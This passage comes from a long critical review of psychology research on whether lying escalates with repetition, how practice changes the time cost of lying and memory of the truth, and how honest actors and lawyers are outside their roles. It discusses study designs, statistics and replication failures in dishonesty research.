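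### The response in the amygdala

Twenty-five of the 55 advisers in the first experiment gave their advice from inside a brain scanner. The scanner tracks blood oxygen, which changes where brain cells are more active. The researchers used an automated summary of 11,406 earlier studies to choose which brain areas to examine, selecting those most closely associated with the word "emotion". These areas were mainly in the amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain.

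Neural adaptation usually means that the brain responds less to a repeated stimulus, such as the same angry face shown many times. Because the lies varied in size from trial to trial, Garrett and colleagues tested whether a lie of a given size produced a weaker response later in the block. They multiplied the size of each lie by the number of trials remaining and divided the result by 100. A £5 lie therefore scored 5 × 0.60 = 3 on the first trial, with 60 trials left, and 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 with ten left. If the brain adapts, its activity should correlate with these scores even after controlling separately for the size of the lie and the passage of time.

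It did when the adviser gained at the partner's expense (t = 2.36, p = 0.027). Activity in the region did not simply fade during the block, so boredom is an unlikely explanation. When lying cost the adviser money, the trend ran the other way and was not significant. That comparison is limited because advisers told almost no lies in that block, so the measured "dishonesty" was mostly random variation in their guesses. The researchers did not scan anyone in the second experiment, so they have no brain data on lies that benefited only a partner.

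They also tested whether a drop in the response came before a bigger lie. For each trial, they divided brain activity by the size of the lie to get a response per pound. The larger the drop in this figure from one trial to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow (t = 2.48, p = 0.021).

### From a brain signal to a feeling

Garrett and colleagues suggest that lying felt less unpleasant to the advisers each time, which made them less reluctant to lie. They are right to call this speculation. Activity in a brain region is strong evidence of a feeling only if the region is rarely active without that feeling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region responds in 60% of emotional tasks and 30% of other tasks, and that half of all tasks are emotional. Activity there would raise the probability that a task is emotional only from 50% to 67%.

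The amygdala also responds to pleasant things, but the researchers consider pleasure a less likely explanation because a region more closely tied to it showed no similar pattern. A review, *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, suggests instead that the amygdala may encode some form of moral standard. Engelmann and Fehr recommend tracking bodily arousal and asking people how they feel as they go on lying, since both measures should also fall if emotion is fading.

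The trial-to-trial result also doesn't show that the weaker brain response caused the bigger lie. An adviser who decides halfway through that the task is just a game may feel less and lie more, without either change causing the other. The two quantities being compared could also be correlated even if the brain signal has no influence on lying, because both are calculated from the current lie. The researchers divide by it to get the response per pound, and subtract it from the next lie to get the growth. Dividing by a very small lie can produce an extreme value.

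The researchers checked their result by pairing one person's brain data with another person's behaviour 1,000 times. More than 95% of these mismatches did not reproduce the effect. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the check addresses the shared term only if the mismatched calculations also included it.

An experiment that changed people's emotions directly would be better evidence of a cause. Garrett and colleagues cite one from 1964, in which students who had taken a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who had taken a placebo. However, the comparison counted only students who had responded to the drug, who may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the experiment did not involve repeated lying. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist not involved in the 2016 research, said in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that the brain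 results needed replicating in a larger sample.

### Other experiments with repeated chances to lie

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the jar experiment. Studies that used other tasks have produced conflicting results on whether lies grow.

Some studies found that dishonesty grew with repetition. In *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions*, 48 people reported die rolls in two blocks, and their average report rose from 3.86 to 4.08 (d = 0.39), where honest reports would average 3.5. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior* also found that dishonesty increased over time, in a game about sharing out power. The players reacted to earlier rounds, so they may have been learning how to win.

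Other studies found that dishonesty did not grow with repetition, or that it declined. The large meta-analysis of die-roll tasks found no clear trend over repeated decisions. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty tended to fall as the first experiment went on. The researchers suggest that the method of payment explains the difference from the jar experiment. Their participants earned money on every trial and may have tired of the reward, whereas the advisers in the jar experiment expected payment for only one trial. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed up this idea in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, which compared pay that accumulates with pay that does not in a 20-round deception task. They focus on satisfaction with pay as a factor in whether dishonesty escalates.

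*Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) is the most extensive recent work on the question. In the main task, people saw dots on either side of a line for one second and reported which side had more. One side paid ten times as much as the other, whether or not the answer was right. In the first experiment, 36 students wrongly chose the better-paid side on 9% of the relevant trials when they were not paid and on 51% when they were.

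Reeck and Ariely count someone as a "continuous" cheater if they gave only the profitable answer through roughly the last tenth of the task. In the first experiment, 53% of the students met this definition, compared with 19% of the 78 participants in the second. In the third, 45% of participants who saw a running total of their earnings met it, compared with 10% of those who saw how often they had chosen each side. Reminding people of what they were doing seems to have kept many of them honest.

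However, the definition doesn't require lying to have increased. It includes people who gave the profitable answer from the first trial, as some did. Better evidence of an increase comes from the researchers' reanalysis of an older study with four paid rounds, in which a rigged slot machine made some people lose money before each round and others win. Continuous cheating rose from 38% to 66% among the losers and from 19% to 26% among the winners.

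Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed the 25 scanned advisers from the jar experiment. This is not an independent replication, since it uses the same data and Dan Ariely was an author of both papers. By Reeck and Ariely's definition, 52% of the advisers became continuous cheaters when they gained at the partner's expense, 72% when both players gained and 8% when lying cost them money. The same people took part in every block, and most who lied continuously under one payment rule did not do so under another. Whatever changed in them during a profitable block did not make them lie regardless of the incentives.

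The third experiment offers a little evidence about attitudes outside the task. Continuous cheaters expected to feel less ashamed of taking a ream of paper from work than other participants did (d = 0.60), but otherwise judged the theft much as the others did. They may have been less prone to shame before the experiment, so this does not show that the cheating changed them.

### Lying after the reward shrinks

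A person who has become more willing to lie should continue to lie more even when there is less to gain. Belot and van de Ven (2019) tested this in *Is dishonesty persistent?* by changing the reward halfway through a selling game.

Each seller privately drew a card, which was green if an imaginary product was good and red if it was bad. The seller then made a claim about the card to a buyer, who guessed its colour. With high incentives, the seller earned €30 if the buyer guessed green and nothing if the buyer guessed red. With low incentives, the amounts were €18 and €12. Sellers met a new buyer each round and never learned what the buyers had guessed.

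The first experiment involved 138 students on an economics course, half of them sellers. These are the shares of sellers with a red card who claimed it was green:

| Order of incentives | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| High, then low | 87% | 27% |
| Low, then high | 48% | 54% |

When the incentives fell, the sellers who had lied at nearly every opportunity lied less than people who had faced the same low incentives from the start. Practice at lying had not made them more willing to lie for a smaller reward, and they may even have been making up for their earlier lies.

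But people may lie less as any such game goes on. A second experiment, with 188 participants who communicated by online chat, therefore included a group with low incentives throughout. In the second half, 49% of sellers in that group lied, compared with 37% of those who had started with high incentives.

Belot and van de Ven express this in a simple model. With low incentives in the second half, the expected share of liars is

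a + φ + λb,

where a is the share who lie for a low reward at the start, φ is the general change over time, and b is the extra lying that a high reward produces. The term λ measures how much of that extra lying persists after the reward falls. The group with low incentives throughout gives a + φ, or 49%, so the estimate of λb is 37 − 49 = −12 percentage points. If lying had become a habit, the number should have been positive. As it stands, it is not statistically different from zero (p = 0.18), so the experiment shows neither habit nor compensation.

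Each group had only about 30 sellers, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Eight rounds may also be too few to form a habit. Even so, this is a closer test of lasting dishonesty than the jar experiment, which did not measure whether lying for money affected advisers' later behaviour.

The two experiments also conflict less than they first appear to. While the reward was high, the sellers' lying rate, if anything, rose from round to round, then dropped suddenly when the reward fell. People may lie more and more as they settle into one profitable situation, then return to their usual standards when the situation changes.

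### Gradual and sudden temptation

Fraudsters often say that they started small. Researchers have tested this in two ways and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, varied how quickly the temptation grew. In one experiment, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved three rounds of maths problems, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the sheets let the researchers identify cheaters later. One group earned $0.25 per correct answer in the first round, $1.00 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third, and a third group earned $2.50 per correct answer throughout.

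The group with gradually rising pay cheated at about twice the rate of the others. The group that earned $2.50 throughout had just as many paid opportunities to cheat, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference. Welsh and colleagues think that people find it easy to excuse a small offence, and then a slightly larger one. Psychologists call excusing one's own misconduct "moral disengagement".

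Reeck and Ariely reanalysed another of these experiments, in which 92 people judged dots. About 12 people (26.1%) became continuous cheaters in the group whose opportunities to cheat increased gradually, compared with about 3 (6.5%) in the group whose opportunities came suddenly near the end. Participants who agreed more with excuses for choosing the wrong side were more likely to cheat continuously, which Reeck and Ariely take as evidence that excuses led to the cheating. But everyone they classified as a continuous cheater had started cheating before answering the questions about excuses. The excuses may have come afterwards, as people may adjust an opinion to fit an essay they have written.

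Bribery seems to follow a different pattern. In four experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to pay a serious bribe when they could do so at once than when they had to offer a smaller one first. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes the first experiment, in which 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for contracts. Some could invite a public official on a private holiday, which guaranteed them an advantage in later rounds. Others, for the same total cost, could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the rounds, and only then on the holiday.

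The researchers suggest that people find it easier to justify one large offence than a series of smaller ones. Participants still rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so they had not persuaded themselves that severe bribery was harmless.

However, this result is difficult to interpret because anyone who refuses to offer the banquet never gets the chance to offer the holiday. In an earlier version of the game, described in *Who Doesn’t?*, this rule kept a considerable share of participants from reaching the second decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people offer the banquet and 60% of those go on to offer the holiday, which is the serious bribe. Only 36% of the whole group then offer the holiday. If 50% would have offered it straight away, the sudden route produces more serious bribery, even though people who had offered the banquet were more likely than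 that to offer the holiday. Even their higher rate would not show that the first bribe led to the second, because people who offer the banquet may be less scrupulous to begin with.

The two sets of findings can both be true. Welsh and colleagues compared groups that eventually faced the same temptation, and Köbis and colleagues tested whether more people committed a serious offence when they reached it gradually or all at once. Telling a small lie may make a larger one easier, even though many large lies come from people who never told a small one first.

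### Making up for earlier wrongs

Lying could also have the opposite effect to escalation, because some people who feel guilty try to compensate by behaving better afterwards. A related theory, moral licensing, holds that people who have just done something good feel entitled to behave worse. Both ideas predict that behaviour will swing back and forth, whereas escalation and the drive to appear consistent predict that it will continue in the same direction.

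In a 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies of moral licensing, Irene Blanken and colleagues estimated an average effect of about d = 0.3. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott later adjusted those results for publication bias and got estimates from roughly zero to 0.2, so the effect may be very small. In a 2016 review, Elizabeth Mullen and Benoît Monin described evidence for both licensing and consistency and tried to identify when each occurs.

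None of this settles how lying affects later honesty, because studies of licensing start with a good deed. The selling game did start with bad deeds, but the apparent compensation shrank to an unreliable 12 points once there was a proper comparison group. Belot and van de Ven also doubt that guilt explains the pattern, because the sellers' lying fell suddenly when the reward fell.

### How reliable dishonesty research is

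These findings come from a field whose published evidence has serious problems. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) examined 286 statistical tests from 99 articles, and 69% were significant. After correcting for publication bias, Bartoš estimated that about 38% of the significant findings would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly (95% confidence interval 26% to 49%). In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one test, the results were more uniform than expected by chance.

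Bartoš stresses that these figures do not show whether any particular article is sound. All the articles also date from before 2019, and research methods may have improved since.

Several well-known findings have failed to replicate. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely reported that people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who had recalled books they read at school, apparently because the commandments reminded them to be honest. When 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,674 participants in total, those who tried to recall the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31), according to FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, an entry in a database of replications. Another finding was that people cheat more when they have to answer quickly, but *Does Honesty Require Time?*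 reports a replication with 428 people in which time pressure made no detectable difference.

A 2012 paper, also co-authored by Ariely, reported that people are more honest on a tax or insurance form if they sign it at the top, before filling it in. In 2020, Ariely, his original co-authors and two colleagues reported in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues) that they could not reproduce the effect in five new experiments or in a large preregistered replication. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after the blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the data in one of its experiments.

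The jar experiment used different data, and no one appears to have shown anything wrong with them. According to the paper's contribution statement, Tali Sharot conceived the study and all four authors, including Ariely, designed it. Neil Garrett collected the data, and he and Sharot analysed them.

Bartoš notes that large samples and very small p-values are signs that a result will replicate. The finding that self-serving lies grow has some of this support, with p-values of 0.001 and below 0.001 in two separate groups of volunteers, though the second group had only 25 people. The main brain results also rest on 25 people, and results with p-values like theirs, 0.027 and 0.021, often fail to replicate. The finding that lies told only for a partner stay level comes from a single experiment, also with 25 people.

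## Effects of lying on memory and on the ease of lying

The advisers who overstated the amount of money in a jar may have told bigger lies as they went on because lying began to bother them less. They may also have got better at it. Lying usually takes more effort than telling the truth, and practice makes most tasks easier. Practice could also affect a liar's memory, since someone who has told a false story several times has two versions of events to keep apart.

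### The extra time a lie takes

Psychologists estimate the effort of lying by subtracting a person's average response time when telling the truth from their average when lying. They call the difference the "cost of lying". For someone who takes 1,500 milliseconds to lie and 1,350 to tell the truth, the difference is 150 milliseconds. Lying presumably takes longer because a liar has to recall the truth, hold it back and come up with something else. In an experiment in *Lying Relies on the Truth*, people answered questions about themselves by moving a games controller towards "yes" or "no" on a large screen. When they lied, their arm movements bent towards the true answer.

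*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) pooled 114 studies with 3,307 participants. People took longer to lie than to tell the truth, by about one standard deviation (d = 1.05) even after a correction for publication bias, though the difference varied a lot between studies. To measure it, researchers need a computer, pressure to answer at once, and at least 20 or so truthful answers and as many lies. Two earlier meta-analyses of interviews, often timed with stopwatches, found almost no difference (d = 0.02 and 0.13). Someone who is reliably slower when lying in the laboratory may therefore sound fluent when lying in conversation.

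Several of the practice studies use a task called the Sheffield lie test. A question such as "Did you buy a newspaper?" appears on a screen with the words "yes" and "no". If the words are blue, the participant must answer truthfully, and if they are yellow, she must lie (for half the participants, the colours are reversed). These instructed lies deceive nobody, because she has already told the researchers the true answers.

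### Practice at lying and at telling the truth

Verschuere, Spruyt and colleagues (2011), in *The Ease of Lying*, gave the test to 63 students in three groups. The researchers mixed the test questions with an equal number of filler questions, and all the students lied on half of the test questions. One group had to lie on every filler, another had to answer every filler truthfully, and a control group had to lie on half of them. The table shows how much lying impaired performance on the test questions, in standard deviations.

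| Group | Share of questions answered with a lie | Cost in time (d) | Cost in errors (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent truth-tellers | 25% | 2.57 | 1.65 |
| Control | 50% | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Frequent liars | 75% | 0.36 | −0.32 |

Frequent truth-telling clearly made lying harder, but the evidence that frequent lying made it easier is weaker. Lying slowed the frequent liars about half as much as it slowed the control group, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.12). For errors, the paper reports a very large difference between the frequent liars and the control group (t = 6.33). The two groups' separate results allow a t of at most about 2.2, so the reported figure probably compares the frequent liars with the frequent truth-tellers.

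The students in that study were still lying often or seldom when the researchers measured how much harder lying was than telling the truth. To find out whether the change lasts, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Lie*, added a phase before the training and another after it, in which all 42 students lied half the time. The training lasted 540 trials. Below, "practised questions" means the filler questions, which the frequent liars always answered with a lie during training and the frequent truth-tellers always answered truthfully.

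| Cost of lying in milliseconds | Before | During training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other questions** | | | |
| Frequent liars | 222 | 53 | 180 |
| Control | 148 | 145 | 171 |
| Frequent truth-tellers | 163 | 239 | 127 |
| **Practised questions** | | | |
| Frequent liars | 111 | – | 24 |
| Control | 226 | – | 131 |
| Frequent truth-tellers | 189 | – | 269 |

On the other questions, the extra time the frequent liars took to lie fell by 169 milliseconds during training, then rose most of the way back. By the last phase, the three groups no longer differed reliably. Any ease the frequent liars gained did not carry over to questions they had not specifically practised lying about.

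Van Bockstaele and colleagues conclude that the gain did last on the practised questions, where the frequent liars ended up taking only 24 milliseconds longer to lie than to tell the truth. But this gap was also smallest for them at the start. It shrank by 87 milliseconds, while the control group's shrank by 95 without any extra lying. The groups diverged mainly because the gap grew by 80 milliseconds for the frequent truth-tellers. Training also repeated each practised question about six times, so a student could simply have learned to press "no" when she saw the one about drinking water.

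Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, found a clearer gain when they told people to speed up. Their 48 participants, in Jinhua, China, saw their own name, birth date and home town mixed with somebody else's. In one block they identified themselves truthfully, and in another they pretended to be the other person. A third then did an unrelated task for 15 minutes. Another third saw their own results, learned that slow answers give liars away, and were told to speed up. The rest got the same instruction and practised with 360 more lies.

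The instruction alone reduced the extra time needed to lie from 112 to 63 milliseconds. Instruction with practice reduced it from 109 to 16, which was no longer reliably different from zero. It did not change in the first group. Roughly half of the improvement therefore needed no practice. The participants practised with the same few names, dates and towns that they saw in the final test. Rehearsing a false identity in this way might make that identity easier to lie about, but the experiment gives no reason to think that other lies would become easier.

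### Why the cost changes, and the default to truth

Switching between tasks slows people down, and frequent liars in these experiments seldom have to switch from truth to lie because they usually tell one lie after another. Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *When deception becomes easy*, removed this advantage by alternating lies and truths on the test questions. Among 121 students, lying then slowed responses by 88 milliseconds for frequent liars, 95 for the control group and 57 for frequent truth-tellers. The earlier pattern was absent from these response times but remained in the error rates, where lying added 1.5 percentage points for frequent liars and 7.2 for frequent truth-tellers.

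In a second experiment, with 68 students, the word "lie" or "truth" appeared for one second before half of the questions, as a reminder of what to do next.

| Average response time (ms) | Lies | Truths | Cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent liars, no reminder | 1,607 | 1,590 | 16 |
| Frequent liars, reminder | 1,598 | 1,432 | 166 |
| Control, no reminder | 1,705 | 1,508 | 197 |
| Control, reminder | 1,587 | 1,426 | 161 |
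| Frequent truth-tellers, no reminder | 1,578 | 1,267 | 311 |
| Frequent truth-tellers, reminder | 1,399 | 1,272 | 126 |

Without a reminder, the frequent liars lied almost as fast as they told the truth. With one, the gap between their lies and their truthful answers was as large as everyone else's, because their truthful answers were about 160 milliseconds faster while their lies were no slower. The frequent truth-tellers lied faster with the reminder and told the truth at the same speed as before. Van Bockstaele and colleagues think people stop keeping in mind whichever instruction they need less often. If they are right, much of the frequent liars' apparent skill at lying in this experiment was a temporary slowness in telling the truth, which a one-second reminder could remove.

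Psychologists often describe truth as the default: the true answer comes first, and a liar has to suppress it. The practice studies suggest that the strength of this default depends on what a person has just been doing. In 2005, Ray Johnson and colleagues found that practice did not reduce the extra difficulty of lying, and doubted that even thousands of trials would remove it. But their participants alternated between blocks of lies and blocks of truths, so each truthful block may have undone the practice before it. If so, anyone who mostly tells the truth outside an experiment should quickly lose any general ease at lying. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* calls the debate about practice heated and unresolved.

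These experiments don't measure honesty, because a volunteer told to lie whenever the letters turn yellow never decides to lie. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs* makes this point about its own instructed-lie test with offenders. Information Manipulation Theory II, which Van Bockstaele and colleagues summarise, does connect ease with willingness. It holds that people who often get what they want by lying tend to keep lying, and may come to find it less demanding. But instructed lies gain the liar nothing. It also seems unlikely that a tenth of a second of extra thinking is what makes someone hesitate to cheat a friend.

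### Denying, pretending to forget and inventing

Otgaar and Baker's *When lying changes memory for the truth* (2018) argues that different kinds of lie affect memory differently. *External and Internal Influences Yield Similar Memory Effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) relates these differences to the mental resources each kind requires. A denial can take one word, whereas an invented story needs consistent details that the liar can repeat later.

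| Kind of lie | Example | Usual effect on memory |
|---|---|---|
| False denial | A witness who saw a knife says there was none | She forgets having talked about the knife, and sometimes forgets the knife |
| Feigned amnesia | A suspect says he can't remember the fight | His memory of the fight weakens |
| Fabrication | A witness describes an accomplice who did not exist | She may later remember the accomplice as real |

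In a typical denial experiment, participants watch a video and then answer an interviewer's questions about it. Some are told to deny certain details. Later, everyone takes a memory test and answers honestly. Battista and Otgaar (2022), in *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory*, report that those who denied a detail are less likely to remember discussing it in the interview, an effect known as denial-induced forgetting. Memory of the event itself seems to suffer only when the denial takes a lot of effort or emotional involvement.

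Romeo, Otgaar and Smeets found both effects using a virtual-reality scene. A week after the interview, participants who had falsely denied details were worse at remembering what they had discussed and what they had seen. Their memory was not impaired for details they had been tested on before the denial, so honestly recalling an event first may protect memory of it. A witness who has forgotten her own denial could later contradict it and appear to be lying, even though she is now telling the truth as she remembers it.

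People who pretend to have forgotten something can end up with a weaker memory of it, according to *The effect of lying on memory in daily life*. One plausible reason is that they rehearse the event less, while honest witnesses refresh their memory each time they describe it. This matters in court because violent offenders often claim memory loss (*More Lies Lead to More Memory Impairments in Daily Life*), and those who fake it may later have some real gaps.

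### Keeping track of where a memory came from

Source monitoring is how people work out where a memory came from. Marcia Johnson and colleagues argued in 1993 that people infer the source from what the memory is like. They tend to conclude that an event happened if the memory has sights, sounds and a setting, and that they imagined it if the memory includes the effort of thinking it up. The student who argued for tuition fees might clearly remember a story about a grateful scholarship holder but not whether she read it or made it up for the debate.

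Lying could make a person either more or less likely to believe the lie. Adding detail to a false event makes the memory of it more like a memory of a real one. But inventing the details takes effort, and a liar who remembers that effort knows that the story is false. The outcome may depend on whether she first forgets the details or the effort of inventing them. In an experiment described in Nautilus' *The George Santos Syndrome*, students had to invent events that were missing from a video they had watched. Eight weeks later, they included their inventions in more than 60% of their descriptions of the video. Even students who had recognised one week later that their inventions were imaginary made this mistake.

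Those students had made something up on request without trying to deceive anyone. The psychologist Danielle Polage has studied lies that people tell to convince a listener. Polage (2012), in *Fabrication inflation increases as source monitoring ability decreases*, found that participants were more likely to come to believe a lie more strongly if they had made it up in a separate session from the final test. This fits the theory, because the memory of inventing the story has time to fade between sessions.

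### Believing one's own story about childhood

In a later experiment, Polage (2017), in *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, compared telling a lie with merely preparing one. Students rated how sure they were that various events had happened to them before the age of ten, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). For each student, the experimenter picked four events with ratings as close to 2 as possible and assigned them at random to four treatments. The student wrote out a false story about one event and then told it to an interviewer, told a story about another without preparation, wrote but did not tell a third, and did nothing with the fourth. The interviewer was supposedly trying to work out which stories were true. These were the changes in belief two weeks later among the 45 students in the analysis:

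| | Told to the interviewer | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared in writing | +1.51 | +0.80 |
| Not prepared | +1.02 | +0.44 |

Belief rose by 1.27 points on average for lies the students told and by 0.62 for events they did not lie about aloud (p = 0.03). Preparation made no reliable difference. The smaller rise shows how much ratings can drift upwards when researchers select items with low scores, as happened with the Swedish essay writers. Even after telling a prepared lie, the average student thought the event probably hadn't happened.

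Polage concludes that trying to deceive someone with a made-up story, and not just creating it, increases belief in it. The design does not quite show that, because participants who told the story also said it aloud, which helps people remember words, and answered eight follow-up questions about it. Adding a group that told the same stories to a listener who knew they were fiction would isolate the effect of trying to deceive.

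Two earlier studies by the same psychologist mostly found the reverse. After lying to convince others that an event had happened, most participants rated it as less likely to have happened than they had before, a result known as fabrication deflation. Lying seems to have strengthened their memory of the truth. Yet 10–16% of participants said they were completely certain that the event they had lied about had really happened.

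These results may conflict less than they seem to. A rating of 2 can fall by only one point but rise by six. Suppose 100 people start at 2, then 60 drop to 1, 25 stay at 2 and 15 rise to 8. The average rises by 0.3 points even though most people have become surer of the truth. The averages from the 2017 experiment could hide a split of this kind. In *Do liars come to believe their own lies?*, a thesis on lying and memory, Li attributes the field's conflicting results to inconsistent methods.

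In Polage's *Liar, liar: Consistent lying decreases belief in the truth* (2018), participants who consistently denied true events came to believe in them less. Those who consistently claimed that false events had happened came to believe in them more, but this effect was smaller.

Polage suggests that cognitive dissonance helps liars come to believe their own stories. In her 2012 research, participants who felt more uncomfortable about lying were more likely to believe their lies, whereas the essay experiments found the opposite. She also found that people who lied often were much more likely to believe their lies than people who seldom lied. This correlation doesn't show whether frequent lying makes people more likely to lose track of the truth or whether people who easily lose track of it lie more.

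Forgetting could in principle affect honesty too. Polage cites research in which people remembered their own unethical acts less vividly than their ethical ones. Those researchers suggested that this forgetting could lead people to repeat their dishonesty because they would feel less guilty. But the volunteers in the studies of instructed lies had little reason to feel guilty in the first place.

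### Instructed lies followed by a free choice

The most direct test of whether practising deception changes honesty would be to have people lie on instruction and then give them a private chance to lie for their own gain. No one appears to have published this experiment. Part of the reason is that response-time studies hardly ever let people lie on their own initiative, as *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* points out. The researchers mostly wanted to detect lies, and they could be sure which answers were lies only if they had asked for them.

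In one experiment, children deceived their opponent less in a competitive game after an adult told them that deception was allowed, according to PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission*. They may have suspected a secret test of their honesty. They may also have reasoned that an opponent who had just allowed lying would expect a lie, so telling the truth would be a better way to trick that opponent. In that case they were no more honest than before. The experiment is only partly relevant to practising deception, because the children had permission to deceive but had not rehearsed any lies.

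The selling game tested sellers after they had already been lying, as this question requires, and they showed no lasting habit of lying once the reward fell. However, they had chosen every lie for profit, so the result may not apply to people who lied because somebody told them to.

Researchers could run the missing experiment mostly with existing methods. The Sheffield lie test already has one group lie on 75% of questions and another on 25%, and both groups could report a private die roll for money straight afterwards. Both would know equally well that the session was about lying, so guesses about its purpose should affect their reports about equally. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2), the researchers would need about 390 people per group, compared with 14 in *Learning to Lie*. They would also need a control group that lied half the time, because in the response-time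 studies, practice at telling the truth changed people at least as much as practice at lying. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell whether the frequent liars had become less honest or the frequent truth-tellers more honest.

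## Honesty outside the role among actors, lawyers and other professionals

The volunteers who practised instructed lies did so for a single session, whereas actors and lawyers spend whole careers saying what a part or a client requires. If such practice makes people more willing to deceive, the effect should appear when actors and lawyers speak for themselves and could gain by lying.

A simple comparison of professions cannot show whether the work changes a person's honesty. Suppose lawyers claimed more winning coin tosses than teachers did. People who lie easily may be drawn to the law, or legal work may make people less honest. Lawyers may also have different standards at work and at home, and may have applied their work standards because the researcher had just asked about their job.

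There is some evidence that people choose work to suit their honesty. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* cites findings that people willing to cheat prefer performance-based pay, which cheating can increase, and that financial advisers with a record of misconduct are more likely to join deceptive firms. It also attributes the lack of generosity among business and economics students mostly to selfish people choosing those subjects. But *Study says it's true of Econ and Business students* (2012) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which these students lied more often than others, and their studies seemed to be part of the cause. Both results could be right, since the first concerns generosity and the second concerns lying.

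Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers, but they can randomly choose which people to remind of their career just before a test of honesty. They can also compare beginners with veterans of the same profession. The most careful tests of this kind have studied bankers, while research on actors has mostly measured something other than honesty.

### Actors

A trained actor can probably sound sincere when she is not, but that is skill at lying and not willingness to lie.

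Psychologists have mainly asked whether playing a part changes how actors see themselves. In *Acting and Personality-Change*, Hannah and colleagues (1994) had 14 student actors describe themselves on a checklist of adjectives four times, starting before rehearsals for a play. This method can detect changes in self-image, but an actor who ticks "impulsive" while rehearsing an impulsive character may just have the word on her mind. With only 14 people in one production, the effect of a part is also hard to separate from the effects of exams or nerves about opening night.

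Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned the brains of 15 actors, nearly all theatre students, while they silently answered questions such as "Would you go to a party you were not invited to?" In one scan the actors answered as themselves, in another as a close friend would, and in a third as Romeo or Juliet, after taking about a minute on average to get into character. Parts of the frontal lobe that are active when people think about themselves were less active when the actors answered in character than when they answered as themselves. Brown and colleagues suggest that this might reflect a "loss of self".

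A fourth scan makes that interpretation doubtful. The actors gave their own answers in an imagined British accent, with instructions not to pretend to be a British person, and activity fell in similar regions, though less strongly. Someone who says what she really thinks in a put-on accent is still sincere, so a drop in this activity doesn't show that a speaker has stopped being honest. One region further back in the brain became more active only when the actors played a character. The scans recorded what happened during the performance, not what the actors were like afterwards.

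Some actors say that characters stay with them. Four experienced actors interviewed in Malta had all played roles that affected them for a time, but the interviews suggested that such actors are unlikely to confuse a character's identity with their own. Researchers also study dissociation, a loosening of the normal link between a person's experiences and their sense of self. One item on the standard questionnaire asks whether people have been accused of lying when they did not think they had lied. A high score on this item suggests trouble with memory or awareness, not a readiness to deceive.

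Outside the theatre, there is evidence that playing a part can change self-image. In 1992, Dianne Tice reported that people who presented themselves as having a trait, such as emotional stability, in front of someone else later described themselves as having more of it than people who had done so anonymously. *Could Acting Training Improve Social Cognition and Emotional Control?*, a review, cites more recent work in which people who imagined being somebody else then rated their own traits as more similar to that person's. Tice's result appears to have no large preregistered replication, and the essay experiments show how much an effect from that period can shrink in one. The result also concerns the traits people claim, so someone who sees herself as calmer after acting calm is reporting a changed belief and might be as honest as before.

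None of these studies gave actors a chance to lie for their own benefit, so they leave open whether acting affects honesty. An actor who played a scrupulous character might in principle become more honest.

### Lawyers

Lawyers differ from actors because some of what they say at work is meant to be believed. American professional rules forbid lawyers to knowingly misstate an important fact to anyone, including an opponent. The rules are looser about bluffing over the lowest offer a client would accept, which negotiators expect. They also often allow lawyers to stay silent when the other side has misunderstood something.

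Surveys suggest that many lawyers would take part in deception that the rules forbid. Art Hinshaw and Jess Alberts asked practising lawyers whether they would take part in a fraudulent negotiation if a client asked them to. Nearly a third were willing, and another 20% weren't sure, according to ASU News' *Hinshaw paper explores negotiation ethics*. In a later analysis, *Gender and Attorney Negotiation Ethics*, Hinshaw and Alberts (2012) found that men and women responded alike to the client's request but differed when the client then proposed a subtler form of the same fraud.

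A lawyer who agrees to this is lying to an outsider on instruction. This is real deception, and worse than anything the laboratory volunteers did, but the lawyer does it within the role and mainly for the client's benefit, so it doesn't show whether the same lawyer would pad an expense claim. Because the survey had no comparison group, it also can't show that lawyers are more compliant than, say, estate agents whose clients ask them to hide damp.

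In *Honesty Among Lawyers*, Cohen, Helzer and Creo (2022) looked at why some lawyers are more forthcoming than others. They asked 215 American lawyers to imagine three negotiations in which the rules did not clearly require them to correct an opponent's mistake. In one, the opposing lawyer wrongly believes that the respondent's client cannot work, although nobody on the client's side said so. The lawyers rated how likely they were to settle without correcting the mistake.

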